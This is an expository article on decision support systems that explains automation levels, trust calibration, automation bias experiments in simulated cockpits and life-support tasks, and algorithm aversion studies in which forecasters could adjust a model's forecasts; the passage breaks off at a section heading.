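# Control, trust and explanation in algorithmic decision support systems

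## What control, trust and explanation mean in a decision support system

A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction, alert or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, judges, social workers and sales forecasters all work with such systems. Much of the vocabulary for studying them comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, where a capable machine and a competent operator sometimes did badly together. Researchers want to know when people decide better with an algorithm's advice than without it, and which design choices make the difference. These choices are how far the user can change or reject the advice, how much the system leads the user to trust it, and what reasons the system shows for it.

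A doctor in an emergency department is seeing a patient with a fever and a fast pulse. The hospital's software uses the patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It displays this risk as a number and shows an alert if the number passes a threshold. The doctor has to decide whether to start antibiotics now.

The number and the alert are the *advice*. An *override* is a decision that departs from the advice, such as withholding antibiotics despite the alert. *User control* is the doctor's power to override the advice, adjust the score, switch the alert off or set when it appears. *Trust* is an attitude, roughly how far she expects the score to help her treat this patient well, whereas *reliance* is what she does with the score. An *explanation* is any information given with the advice about why the algorithm produced it, such as a line naming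 the pulse and the white-cell count as the inputs that raised the score most.

Trust in a system does not always match reliance on it. A doctor who has little trust in the system's score may follow it anyway because the hospital requires a written reason for every override. She may also trust the score but never open it because four other patients are waiting.

### Stages and levels of automation

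In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four stages at which a machine can take over work from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the sepsis case, pulling the pulse and laboratory results from the record is acquisition, computing the risk is analysis, deciding to start antibiotics is choosing an action, and placing the order with the pharmacy is carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a hospital can automate acquisition and analysis completely and leave the choice and the order to the doctor.

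A ten-level scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank describes how far the choice of action is automated. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself, and the levels differ only in whether the person is told afterwards. At level 10 the computer ignores the person altogether.

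Decision support sits between levels 2 and 5. Level 6 is a borderline case, since a distracted doctor may let the veto period run out without making a decision. The difference between analysis and recommendation also matters. A system that shows only a 30% risk leaves the doctor to judge what risk justifies antibiotics, while an alert already contains that judgement because somebody at the hospital or the vendor chose the threshold.

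The scale leaves out much of what designers vary. Two systems at level 4 can differ in whether the suggestion appears before or after the doctor has formed her own view, and in whether dismissing it takes one click or a written paragraph of justification. Critics object that a single ladder implies that more automation always means less human control, when a designer might want a high degree of both. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The levels are more useful for describing roughly what a system does than for ranking systems.

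### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Having authority over a decision does not guarantee that a person uses it well. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people and automation go wrong together. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. It includes omission errors (missing a problem because the aid did not flag it) and commission errors (acting on wrong advice against other available evidence). *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so part of the responsibility for an operator's bad override can lie with designers and managers.

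False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are numerous when the condition is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of women have cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women, so only about 7% of positive results are correct. If the same figures applied to a sepsis alert, a doctor who had learned to dismiss it would be right more than nine times in ten, but she would miss nearly every case the alert was meant to catch. The hospital would do better to review the alert's threshold than to call her irrational.

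*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes failures caused by too much trust in automation and by too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

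Their review explains such cases mainly through trust, an attitude that links belief to action. A person forms beliefs about what the automation can do. These beliefs shape trust, trust influences the intention to rely on the automation, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances permit. Trust matters most where the automation is too complex for the user to understand completely. It is *calibrated* when it matches the automation's real capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability and leads to misuse, and distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse.

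Calibration in this sense is fairly coarse, so Lee and See add two finer properties. *Resolution* is how well trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose a doctor works at two hospitals, one with an excellent sepsis score and one with a mediocre score. If she trusts both about equally, her trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. It is low if the doctor trusts "the software" as a whole, without separating its sepsis score from its drug-dose warnings, or if her trust does not change on a day when the laboratory results are arriving late.

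The finer properties matter because a user's trust can match a system's average accuracy without helping her decide when to follow its advice. A doctor who knows that a yes/no alert is right 80% of the time might follow it in a random 80% of cases. She would then be right only 68% of the time, because she would follow good advice in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and reject bad advice in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Always following the alert would make her right 80% of the time. She needs some way to tell which cases the alert gets wrong.

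Users' trust depends on more than a system's success rate. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a system's worst behaviour strongly affected trust, and users remained suspicious of a system that had started out unreliable even after it improved. Small faults with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant error. People kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, presumably because they could work around it. Telling doctors when a sepsis score fails may therefore help them more than improving its average performance.

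On this account, three kinds of information can support trust: performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built and for what range of uses). Most explanations supply process information. A track record supplies performance information, and a note that the developers tested the score only on adults supplies information about purpose. The resulting advice to designers is to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." Lee and See separate *trustworthy* automation, which performs reliably, from *trustable* automation, whose capabilities a user can judge. Following their advice can mean giving up some capability, because the most accurate algorithm may be very hard to understand. They think a simpler, less capable one could sometimes give better results when a person has to work with it.

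### How researchers measure reliance

Trust questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect, but they predict behaviour poorly because self-confidence, workload and lack of time also affect whether people act on their trust. In one experiment in the review by Lee and See, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated aid that was modelled on their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In another, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation monitored it better than people who scored low, detecting 53.4% of its failures compared with 18.7%.

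Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also distinguish attitude from behaviour. A user may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with her, while another may have to rely on a system she distrusts. Neither attitude shows whether the user followed the advice in the right cases. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that objectively measured appropriate reliance, meaning whether people follow advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, so the measurements are better established than their application to experienced professionals.

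Counting how often the user's final decision agrees with the advice is objective, but it does not show whether the advice influenced the decision. If a doctor was already going to give antibiotics and the alert recommends them, her decision looks the same whether she deferred to the alert or never looked at it. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, examined four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 practitioners and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and the algorithm reached 81%, yet the effect of the advice on the quality of decisions varied widely between settings and was largest in reading X-rays. In the MRI study, clinicians tended to keep their first answers, which limited any benefit from the advice.

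The usual remedy is to ask twice. The participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 online participants judged from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, then saw the output of a screening tool and gave a final answer. With the true diagnosis known, a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues yields four informative outcomes:

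- *Correct reliance on the algorithm*: the first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the user switches.
- *Incorrect self-reliance*: the first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the user stays put. This is a form of under-reliance, the rejection of right advice.
- *Correct self-reliance*: the first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the user stays put.
- *Over-reliance*: the first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the user switches.

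Two ratios summarize the four counts. Relative reliance on the algorithm is the share of cases in which the user switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A perfect user scores 1 on both. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never changes their answer scores 0 and 1. A single figure would not distinguish these habits.

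The calculation excludes cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, since they cannot show whether the person deferred or judged independently. This loses information because, as Campagner and colleagues point out, advice can also change how confident a person feels. A doctor who becomes surer of a wrong diagnosis because the software agrees may stop looking for alternatives, but neither ratio measures this harm because her answer stays the same.

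The first answer may not stay independent for long, either. von Felten and colleagues had trained one version of their tool on data with too many dengue cases, and they noticed that repeated exposure to advice could influence participants' answers on later patients before any advice appeared. The procedure is also somewhat artificial, because the doctor in the emergency department usually sees the score before committing to an answer, and making her commit first may change how she treats the score.

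### A hundred cases

These distinctions matter when someone reports that a new design has raised accuracy. Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes/no decisions with an algorithm that is right on 80 of them. She follows 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. When the advice is right, she makes 72 correct decisions. When it is wrong, she follows it 12 times and rejects it 8 times, and because there are only two options, each rejection is a correct decision. Her total is 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions, the same as the algorithm would have reached without her, because the 8 errors she caught were offset by the 8 pieces of right advice she rejected.

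Now the hospital redesigns the screen, perhaps with a bolder alert, and both rates rise by 5 points. The doctor follows 95% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, and accuracy rises to 76 + 7 = 83%. The hospital could report a three-point improvement and say that the doctor and the algorithm together do better than the algorithm alone. But the gap between the two rates is still 30 points, so by that measure the doctor is no better at telling right advice from wrong, and she now catches 7 errors instead of 8. (The gap is the simplest measure of discrimination. Signal-detection statistics stretch the scale near 100% and would show some improvement.) Accuracy rose because she follows more advice overall, which raises accuracy whenever an algorithm is right more than half the time.

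A different redesign might leave her following 90% of the right advice but only 45% of the wrong advice. Her accuracy would again be 72 + 11 = 83, but this time she would catch 11 errors.

The two ratios can distinguish these users. To compute them, we assume that the doctor alone would be right on 70% of cases, both when the algorithm is right and when it is wrong, and that she never abandons an answer that the advice agrees with. She then starts out wrong on 24 of the 80 cases with correct advice and right on 14 of the 20 cases with wrong advice.

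| User | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Errors caught, of 20 | Final accuracy | Relative reliance on the algorithm | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 8 | 80% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| More compliant | 95% | 65% | 7 | 83% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| More discerning | 90% | 45% | 11 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

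All four users score above the 70% the doctor would score alone, which researchers call *augmentation*. *Synergy* means beating both the doctor alone and the algorithm alone, which here requires more than 80%. The compliant and discerning users both achieve it. The compliant user needs the 30-point gap between how often she follows right and wrong advice for this, because someone who follows both at the same rate can never do better than this algorithm.

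Higher accuracy alone therefore does not show better calibrated trust. Raees and Papangelis argue that people who merely comply with an accurate system will perform well, even though their reliance is not appropriate. The difference should matter to a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge to catch the software's mistakes, because the compliant user catches 7 of them and the discerning user catches 11. If the hospital only wants more correct decisions, either user will do, since both are right 83% of the time.

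The example is simpler than real work. With three possible diagnoses, the doctor can reject wrong advice and still choose the wrong diagnosis. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although missing a case of sepsis and prescribing unnecessary antibiotics differ in how much harm they do.

### Where the aims collide

Control can reduce accuracy. In a yes/no decision, overrides improve on the algorithm only if more than half of them reject wrong advice, which is harder to achieve when the algorithm is better. If the original doctor keeps the same habits but uses an algorithm that is right in 95 of 100 cases, she will on average catch 2 of its 5 errors and reject 9.5 pieces of right advice. Her accuracy will be 87.5%, compared with 95% for the algorithm alone. Removing the override would restore accuracy to 95%, but she could no longer correct the algorithm's errors, and she might refuse to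 use the system. Many people show *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human judgement even when the algorithm is more accurate.

Explanation can make users less likely to scrutinise advice. A line listing the main inputs may help the doctor notice that the score rests on a mistyped temperature, but it may also just make the advice look well founded. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures, and a survey of more than 1,400 people who judged websites partly by whether they gave a street address and showed photographs of the organisation. None of these features shows whether the advice is right. An explanation should therefore lead users to reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, which is a harder test than whether they like it or feel that they understand it.

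Checking takes time, and users may resent it. Operators whose only task was to watch an automated system detected almost all of its failures, but they missed more when they had other work to do, and experienced pilots did no better. A designer can add a step that makes a doctor think before she accepts the advice, such as entering her own estimate first, but this leaves her less time for the next patient and gives her another reason to work around the software. Skipping some checks may even be sensible, since, as Lee and See note, an operator can weigh the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the algorithm errs, how much harm an error does and how long the check takes.

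## A simulated cockpit with and without an automated aid

Advice is easiest to check when a second source, known to be right, is on the same screen. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick built a task of this kind with NASA funding and gave only half of their participants an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the full method and results. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the journal article on the first experiment.

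Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds on a desktop computer. In one part of the screen, they used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another, a symbol crossed a map, and they had to press a red or blue button whenever it passed a waypoint. A third part showed gauges. When a gauge went into its red zone, participants had ten seconds to press the matching button before it returned to normal. If three gauges went red at once, they had to press a separate reset button. In the last part, forty participants received messages from the aid that announced events and recommended a response. The other forty received none.

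The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. On six it gave no message, so a participant who waited for one would make an omission error. On the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, so a participant who followed it would make a commission error. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

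Aided participants missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average (41%), and unaided participants missed 0.18 (3%). Aided participants also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one of them followed none, and nine followed all six. Yet the aided group gave more correct responses overall:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
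| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The figure of about 6 is what remains of the unaided total after subtracting the other two rows.)

The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the events it got wrong. If people used a worse aid in the same way, it would still raise the total as long as it failed on fewer than about a fifth of events. Scoring was more lenient on the six unannounced events, where any response, even the wrong button, counted as noticing the event. This may be why the unaided group scored 97% on those events and only 82% on the ordinary ones.

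A participant who only pressed the buttons the aid recommended would have scored 88. The aided group averaged 88.67, so their own judgement added almost nothing to the aid's. On average, they caught between five and six of its twelve errors but went wrong on five events it had handled correctly. This is augmentation with hardly any synergy, although the gauges and the map showed everything needed for a perfect score.

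### Two inconsistencies in the NASA report

Skitka's NASA discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but missing 2.44 of six events means noticing 59% of them. The journal article seems to have had the right figure. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the article, gives a 41% miss rate for these events and a 65% error rate when the aid gave false prompts. The NASA discussion most likely applied the 65% commission error rate to the wrong events.

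The other inconsistency matters more, because it concerns whether trust in the aid led people into errors. After the task, participants estimated on average that the aid had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives had been right. The true figure was 94% for both. Skitka writes that the participants who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her correlation table shows the opposite. In the table, participants who thought the aid had given wrong directives more often made fewer omission errors (r = −0.35) and fewer commission errors (r = −0.44). Her text calls these estimates of failure "perceived system reliability", and reversing the sign in that way would produce this contradiction.

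The table also fits the other correlations better. Participants who felt that they could hand responsibility for the gauges and waypoints to the aid made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). Doubt was therefore associated with fewer errors, but the correlations come from 39 people who answered after the task. Some of them may have rated the aid poorly because they had noticed its mistakes, in which case the doubt came from the checking. On average, participants thought the aid was worse than it was and still followed most of its wrong directives, so excessive trust alone does not easily explain their errors.

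### A second person, a prompt and a warning

Skitka's second experiment tested two obvious remedies, adding another person and telling people to check. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in two-person crews. In a crew, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did two-digit multiplications that stood in for other flight duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

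The experimenters also varied the training. They told one group that it could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and a second group that it had to. They gave a third group the same order and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. The second person and the prompt made no significant difference to either. Participants trained about the two kinds of error made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 among those told they could check and 3.31 among those told they must. The difference between the latter two groups was not significant, so telling participants that they must check had no demonstrable effect. None of the training reduced omission errors. Awareness of automation bias, which the European Union's AI Act makes part of human oversight, therefore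 reduced only commission errors, and the trained group still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

One reason for the difference may be that a wrong directive can prompt the person to remember the training. To catch an event the aid missed, the person has to keep checking the instruments without any prompt, while nothing seems to be happening.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published the crew experiment as a journal article, whose abstract describes teams and solo performers as equally likely to make both kinds of error. This claim is somewhat stronger than the data support because, judging by the spread of the scores, an experiment with 48 crews of each kind would usually fail to detect a benefit of half an error per crew. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic and could not press the buttons, quite unlike double reading in mammography, where two people each judge the image.

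### Professional pilots

Undergraduates working for course credit have little at stake, but airline pilots have also acted on a false alert. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

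Some participants may not have realised that they had skipped the check. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked pilots of highly computerised aircraft how they had reached their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If a hospital or an airline asks its staff whether they verified an alert, staff could sincerely but mistakenly say yes.

Mosier and colleagues also made pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This comparison was made after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more inclined both to check and to feel responsible. Experience does not reliably protect against errors either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that Mosier's group found experienced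 pilots more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

The false-fire flights had no comparison group without the alert, so they cannot show how many pilots would have shut down an engine anyway. Two other experiments had one. In a 1992 simulation, recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises the results: pilots made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when its information was accurate, and fewer when it was not. The loss was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified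 the type of icing. So professionals, like the students, did better with good advice and worse with bad advice than they did without any.

### Not checking, discounting, and looking without seeing

A person can follow wrong advice without checking the other evidence, or after checking it and deciding that the advice outweighs it. These cases would need different remedies, since a reminder to check doesn't help someone who has already checked and still preferred the computer's advice.

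Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving people all the evidence. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show engine 2 failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. On average they showed no bias towards the computer, and most followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people made commission errors in the simulator because they failed to look at the gauges, not because they discounted them. The scenario also removed a confound. In the simulator, the aid had usually recommended doing something while the gauges implied doing nothing, so some commission errors might have reflected a preference for acting. But the students had no tracking task to attend to, so the experiment cannot show how a busy person would treat a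 contradiction.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated process. Researchers had mostly studied it separately from automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as overlapping. In their account, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and the person gives the automated task less of it. Someone who accepts an aid's diagnosis without opening the relevant readings saves attention in the same way.

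Manzey and colleagues describe how the habit could build up. Each piece of good advice raises trust, which makes checking seem less necessary. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequence, so the person skips more. A failure has the opposite effect, and in their experiments failures had stronger effects than a run of good advice. Earlier studies by Manzey's group also found that participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail.

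Competition between tasks cannot fully explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias even when people had only one task, such as reading electrocardiograms with a computer's interpretation alongside.

Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule to study what people checked. Its readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so the software recorded every check. Fifty-six engineering students trained for several hours. Fourteen then diagnosed faults by hand, and 42 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis. The aid came in three versions, which differed in how much of the repair they automated. The experimenters had warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and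 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 who erred, 7 had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was false.

The timing of the clicks suggested that those 11 had kept up the routine of clicking without taking in what the readings showed, rather than discounting what they saw. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit, while students who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

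Timing is indirect evidence, since a person who notices a contradiction and immediately dismisses it would also keep to the usual pace. A second experiment, with 88 students, stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked what they had opened and how the readings related to each other. Students who had opened everything but could not report the contradiction had failed to take in what they looked at, while those who reported it but had still accepted the diagnosis had discounted it. Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors can arise in both ways, as well as from incomplete checking. The method relies on memory over a few seconds, which calls for some caution because the pilots recalled cues that were never there.

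An organisation that monitors whether its staff open the evidence cannot tell from this whether they have taken it in. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 would have passed such a check.

### Is it a bias or a sensible economy?

Calling this behaviour a bias implies that people should have acted differently. One could defend the students with Lee and See's point that skipping a check can be sensible when failures are rare.

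In the cockpit experiment, the aid issued 94 directives, of which 6 were wrong. If a check always exposes a wrong directive, checking every directive is worthwhile only when obeying a wrong one is more than about 16 times as bad as having to make a check (94 divided by 6). A student who preferred tracking the target well to glancing at a gauge before every button press may have judged this trade-off correctly.

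The defence looks even stronger for omission errors, because the aid gave anyone a reason to look at the gauges less often. The trials lasted 4,000 seconds in total and a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, so catching every gauge event took about 400 glances. Those glances would find 78 events without the aid, or about one for every five glances, but with the aid only four events went unannounced, or one for every hundred glances.

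The experiment provides evidence against this defence. If neglecting the gauges had saved the aided students attention, they should have tracked better or found the task easier. But their tracking was not significantly better than that of the unaided students, who made all the glances at the gauges, and they reported just as much difficulty and effort. The aided students also thought that about 18% of the directives were wrong. At that rate, checking is worthwhile once an error is more than five or six times as bad as the effort of checking.

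These results don't show whether the students checked too little, because the experimenters never said how much a missed gauge mattered compared with a poorly tracked target. Without those relative weights, there is no best amount of checking to compare the students with. The later experiment by Manzey and colleagues comes closer to providing such a standard, because they worked out in advance which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis. Over time, their students dropped checks that were useful but not necessary and kept up more than 90% of the necessary ones, which is a sensible way to save effort. But the aid failed only once, after a long run of correct diagnoses, and a single failure cannot show whether a person's level of checking suits an aid that fails at a known rate.

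The effort of checking can excuse people who did not look, but not someone who has seen the contradiction and knows that the gauges are always right, because that person has already made the effort. Jovchevski and colleagues draw a similar line. In *weak* automation bias, the user does not consult available evidence, which they regard as a kind of negligence. In *strong* automation bias, the user knows of the contrary evidence and defers to the system anyway, giving up the judgement that was the reason for having a person there. They add that a mistake made under an unreasonable workload should not count as automation bias. Looking without seeing falls between their two types, because the user has consulted the evidence but remains unaware of what it shows. It is also hard to defend as a way to save effort, since the students opened the readings and gained nothing from doing so.

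Part of the disagreement is about what "bias" means. Some philosophers use the word for any assumption that narrows the possibilities when the evidence leaves several open, without implying a fault. Others reserve it for a systematic departure from a norm. The gap between 41% and 3% is enough to establish a bias in the first sense. Establishing one in the second sense requires a norm, and the experiments provide a clear norm only for people who noticed the contradiction.

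Skitka concluded that the effect is unique to automated settings, but the cockpit experiment only compared having an automated aid with having no aid. A human assistant who called out 94% of the events might have made the students just as inattentive. Skitka herself explained why the crews did no better by saying that people tend to put in less effort when they share a task with someone else, which suggests that a human assistant would have a similar effect. Testing this would require a third group that received the same messages, including the same twelve mistakes, from a person.

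## Forecasters who may adjust the algorithm's answer

Skitka's students followed an automated aid even when it was wrong, but forecasters often refuse to use a statistical model that is more accurate than they are. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traced part of this under-reliance to seeing the model make mistakes.

In their first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers for an MBA programme. They read eight facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates on a measure of success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. In a practice round of 15 applicants, one group learned how far off their own forecasts were, a second saw the model's forecasts and errors, and a third got both kinds of feedback. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then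 chose whether their bonus for the next ten applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

The model was more accurate in all five studies in the paper. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and nearly twice as large when ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. Across the studies, 741 participants saw both the model and a human perform, and 83% of them saw the model do better. The 741 were still less likely to bet on the model than participants who had never seen its forecasts. When only those who saw the model do better were counted, the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

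Seeing the model err lowered participants' confidence in it in all four of those studies, while seeing a human make larger errors lowered their confidence in the human in only one. Participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

### Ten points of adjustment

People in these studies tended to think that models weigh information more consistently, but that humans are better at spotting exceptions and learning from mistakes. They may therefore avoid models because they cannot correct a forecast that looks wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept a model whose forecasts they could change.

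In Study 1, 288 participants predicted the percentiles of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They read that a model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The bonus was $5 for an average error of up to 5 percentiles and fell by $1 for every additional 5 percentiles of error. One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones. If they chose the model, a second group could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace any 10 of its 20 forecasts. A fourth group didn't have to choose, and saw all the model's forecasts and used them as they liked.

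When forecasters could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% of those who could replace ten forecasts. Those who chose the model changed less than they were allowed to, on average. In the 10-point group, they moved the forecasts by an average of 4.71 points. In the group with ten replacements, they changed an average of 8.54 forecasts, and 39% used all ten. The ten forecasts open to change moved by an average of 10.58 points, more than twice as far as in the 10-point group.

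Participants who could not adjust the model's forecasts made larger errors on average than any of the other three groups. They were no worse at forecasting, but fewer of them used the model. In the free-use group, nobody's average error was above 28 points, probably because everyone had the model's forecast as a starting point.

Two larger online studies repeated the comparison, one with the airline task and one with the test scores:

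| Study | Chose the model when they could not change it | When they could move every forecast | When they could replace ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 points) | 73% |
| 2: airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3: test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (10 points), 71% (5 points), 68% (2 points) | not tested |

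In Study 3, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose to use the algorithm. Nearly as many chose it with a limit of 2 points as with a limit of 10, even though 2 points gave them almost no influence over a forecast that was typically off by 17.5. All three groups that could adjust the forecasts were more accurate than the group that could not.

Choosing the model more often did not always lead to better forecasts. In Study 2, participants who could replace ten forecasts chose the model far more often than those who could change none, but their accuracy was about the same. Some participants who used the model made its forecasts worse by changing them a lot. Accuracy was slightly better under the 5-rank limit, but the difference could have been due to chance.

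Study 4 tested how people responded to learning how far off their forecasts were after using the model. In the first round, 818 participants each made ten forecasts. The experimenters assigned them to use the model's forecasts unaltered, adjust them by up to 10 points, or adjust them freely. After learning their results, only those who had used the unaltered model became significantly less satisfied with the process and less confident in it, although their forecasts had been slightly better than the others'. For a second round of ten, participants could choose the unaltered model, their own judgement or an adjustable model. The unaltered model was chosen by 30% of those who had been able to adjust forecasts in the first round and 12% of those who had not.

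In the second round, people who chose limited adjustment had an average error of 17.90 points, compared with 18.20 for those who used the model alone, 20.25 for those who chose free adjustment and 24.50 for those who relied on themselves. These people picked their own method, but the experimenters randomly assigned who was offered limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better. Dietvorst and colleagues describe this as better long-term performance, although the experiment had only two rounds in one online session.

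### When control pays for itself

If people know nothing that the model lacks, their adjustments will usually make its forecasts worse. Giving them control can still reduce the total error because more of them use the model. Let *M* be the model's average error, *H* the error of people who forecast alone, and *c* the error that adjusting adds. A share *p* of people use the model when they cannot change it, and a larger share *q* when they can. The average error is *pM* + (1 − *p*)*H* without control and *q*(*M* + *c*) + (1 − *q*)*H* with it, so control lowers the error when

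*c* < (1 − *p*/*q*)(*H* − *M*).

Suppose the model errs by 17.5 points and people alone by 24.5, close to the figures in these experiments. If 32% of people use the model, as in Study 1 without control, the average error is 22.3 points. If letting people adjust the model's forecasts raises that share to 76% and the adjustments add 1 point of error, the average falls to 19.9. Control would still reduce the average error as long as the adjustments added less than about 4 points. In Study 4, people who could adjust freely erred by about 2 points more than people who used the model alone, so even free adjustment would reduce the average error in this example. Limited adjustment did not measurably increase error.

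Letting people adjust the model's forecasts may not reduce the group's average error if most of them already use the model. If control raises uptake only from 90% to 95%, the group benefits only if the adjustments add less than about 0.4 points of error, so an added error of 1 point would leave it worse off. An employer who could require everyone to use the unaltered model would get an average error of 17.5, lower than if people could choose whether to use the model, with or without adjustments.

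The formula also assumes that the people who refuse the model forecast equally well in both groups, but in Study 2 they did not. Those who could have replaced ten of the model's forecasts erred by 9.02 ranks on average, compared with 7.70 for those who could not change any.

But adjustments can reduce the error if the forecaster has relevant information that the model lacks. When they do, *c* is negative, and giving the forecaster control is worthwhile even if it doesn't raise uptake. Participants in the test-score experiments had little such information because they and the model had the same nine facts.

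### Experiments that found the opposite

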